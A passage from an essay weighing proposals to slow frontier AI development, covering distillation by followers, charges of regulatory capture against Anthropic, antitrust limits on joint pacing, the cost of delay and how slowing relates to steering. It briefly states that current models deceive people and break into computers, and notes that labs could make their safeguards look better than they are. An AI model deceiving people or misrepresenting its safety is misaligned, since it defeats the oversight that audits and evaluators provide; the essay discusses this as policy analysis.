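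Developers outside the agreement are harder to deal with. If they are six months behind and keep their pace while the leading companies halve theirs, they will catch up in a year. After that, the leaders' restraint will no longer determine what AI can do. The followers might slow down too, because some of them train their models on the answers of the leaders' stronger models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has called for action against industrial-scale distillation, and says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

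An agreement among American companies could therefore gain a useful but limited period, perhaps long enough to negotiate a wider agreement. Amodei intends his third step to produce that wider agreement, but he also wants to keep American controls on chip exports to China. The controls may preserve the American lead that makes a slowdown feasible, but they may also make China less willing to cooperate.

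### Who benefits from the rules

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping the rules to suit itself. Anthropic's motives had already drawn suspicion in the middle of the year, when it raised the idea of a pause. Scientific American noted then that the company had confidentially filed to go public days earlier.

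The political communication scholar David Karpf is also suspicious, though he wants AI companies to face more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, and says that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. But he thinks the company that is winning the race shouldn't set the rules. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. He also criticises Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks listen to their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, and an evaluator invited in by a company has no such power.

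Amodei proposed legislation in November, after Karpf wrote this, and the proposal answers part of his criticism. The charge of favouritism also depends on the type of rule. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company about as much as a large one, so they favour the large one unless the law exempts its smaller rivals. A cap favours the leader's rivals, because it stops the leader first and lets them catch up. A self-interested leader therefore has good reason to support audits and oppose caps. Anthropic's record fits this only partly, because it has criticised the perplexity cap but has also offered to help develop shared measures and delayed its own model.

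### Antitrust law

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint promise to build AI more slowly closely resembles such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Within days, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

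Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption would be risky because companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop AI can easily move on to discussing prices.

A law would avoid most of this problem, because companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with each other. Pachocki's idea, as Kaplan describes it, is for each lab to adopt common limits on its own. That is probably legally safer than signing a contract, but a court might still find that the labs had an agreement if they all adopted the same limit after discussing it in public. So the legal difficulty is a stronger objection to voluntary pacing than to slowing AI in general.

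### What a delay costs and what it is for

Amodei mentions in his essay calling for a slowdown that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can speed up medicine as much as he expects, people will die because of a delay. Suppose a one-year delay leads to five million deaths. It would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 1 in 1,600, counting only the eight billion people now alive. Anyone who takes the danger seriously would consider that a small reduction, but a delay does not lower the risk automatically. If every new generation of AI carries the same risk of irreversible failure, spreading the generations over more years does not reduce the total risk.

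People have to use the time that slowing AI development gives them. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used it well. He writes that studying the dangers of agents with the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can study them to learn how to prevent this. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

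This is a fair point about alignment research, but governments didn't need capable models to prepare. They could have spent 2023 working out how to audit chips or verify an international agreement, which would have left less to request in the July letter three years later.

The companies might also use the time badly. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that labs under a cap would spend it looking for better ways to train models. A limit that ends when companies have met a safety condition gives them a reason to do the safety work, whereas a fixed wait ends whether or not they do it. But such a condition also gives them a reason to make their safeguards look better than they are, so someone outside the company has to check them.

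### How slowing and steering fit together

Buterin reportedly supports slowing the race to build data centres. This is a smaller change from his February post than it seems, because he had already suggested temporary cuts in computing power in 2025. Slowing construction is a crude measure because it leaves less computing power for finding new drugs and repairing software as well as for training dangerous models. But data centres are hard to hide, and if the restriction applies to every company, nobody has to decide which of them deserves to be ahead. That makes it compatible with Buterin's objection to Plan C, under which the more responsible companies would race ahead and use their lead to make AI safer.

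Plan C also gains less time than it may appear to, because a company six months ahead can stop for only about six months before a rival catches up. To stop for two years, it needs a two-year lead, which it can get only by racing, and its rivals will probably race harder in response. A joint slowdown can last longer than any company's lead. The best argument for Plan C is that it doesn't need anyone else's consent, whereas a joint slowdown does and may never happen.

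Efforts to slow AI development and efforts to steer it compete for some of the same people and political attention. An engineer who resigns in protest can no longer build monitoring software at the company, and a legislature that has just fought over waiting periods may have little patience left for a bill on liability for agents. Larsen and colleagues considered whether a cap on perplexity would crowd out better rules, and judged that having any real standard to build on most likely mattered more than that risk.

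In other ways, slowing AI development and steering it depend on each other. If dangerous hacking tools arrive a year later, a hospital that installs security updates once a month will get twelve more rounds of updates, but only if somebody has written them. Amodei now wants to steer and to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Larsen and Dean's plan does both, since every chip moved from capabilities research to safety research slows the former and speeds up the latter.

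Slowing AI development conflicts with steering it when steering depends on being ahead. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread to its competitors, and admits that this works better if Anthropic leads, but that leading also accelerates the field. People who want to steer AI by building its most capable models have to show that their influence on how others build AI justifies the speed they add. Defences such as air filters and software repairs don't require a lead, so people who work on them can support a slowdown without setting back their own plans.
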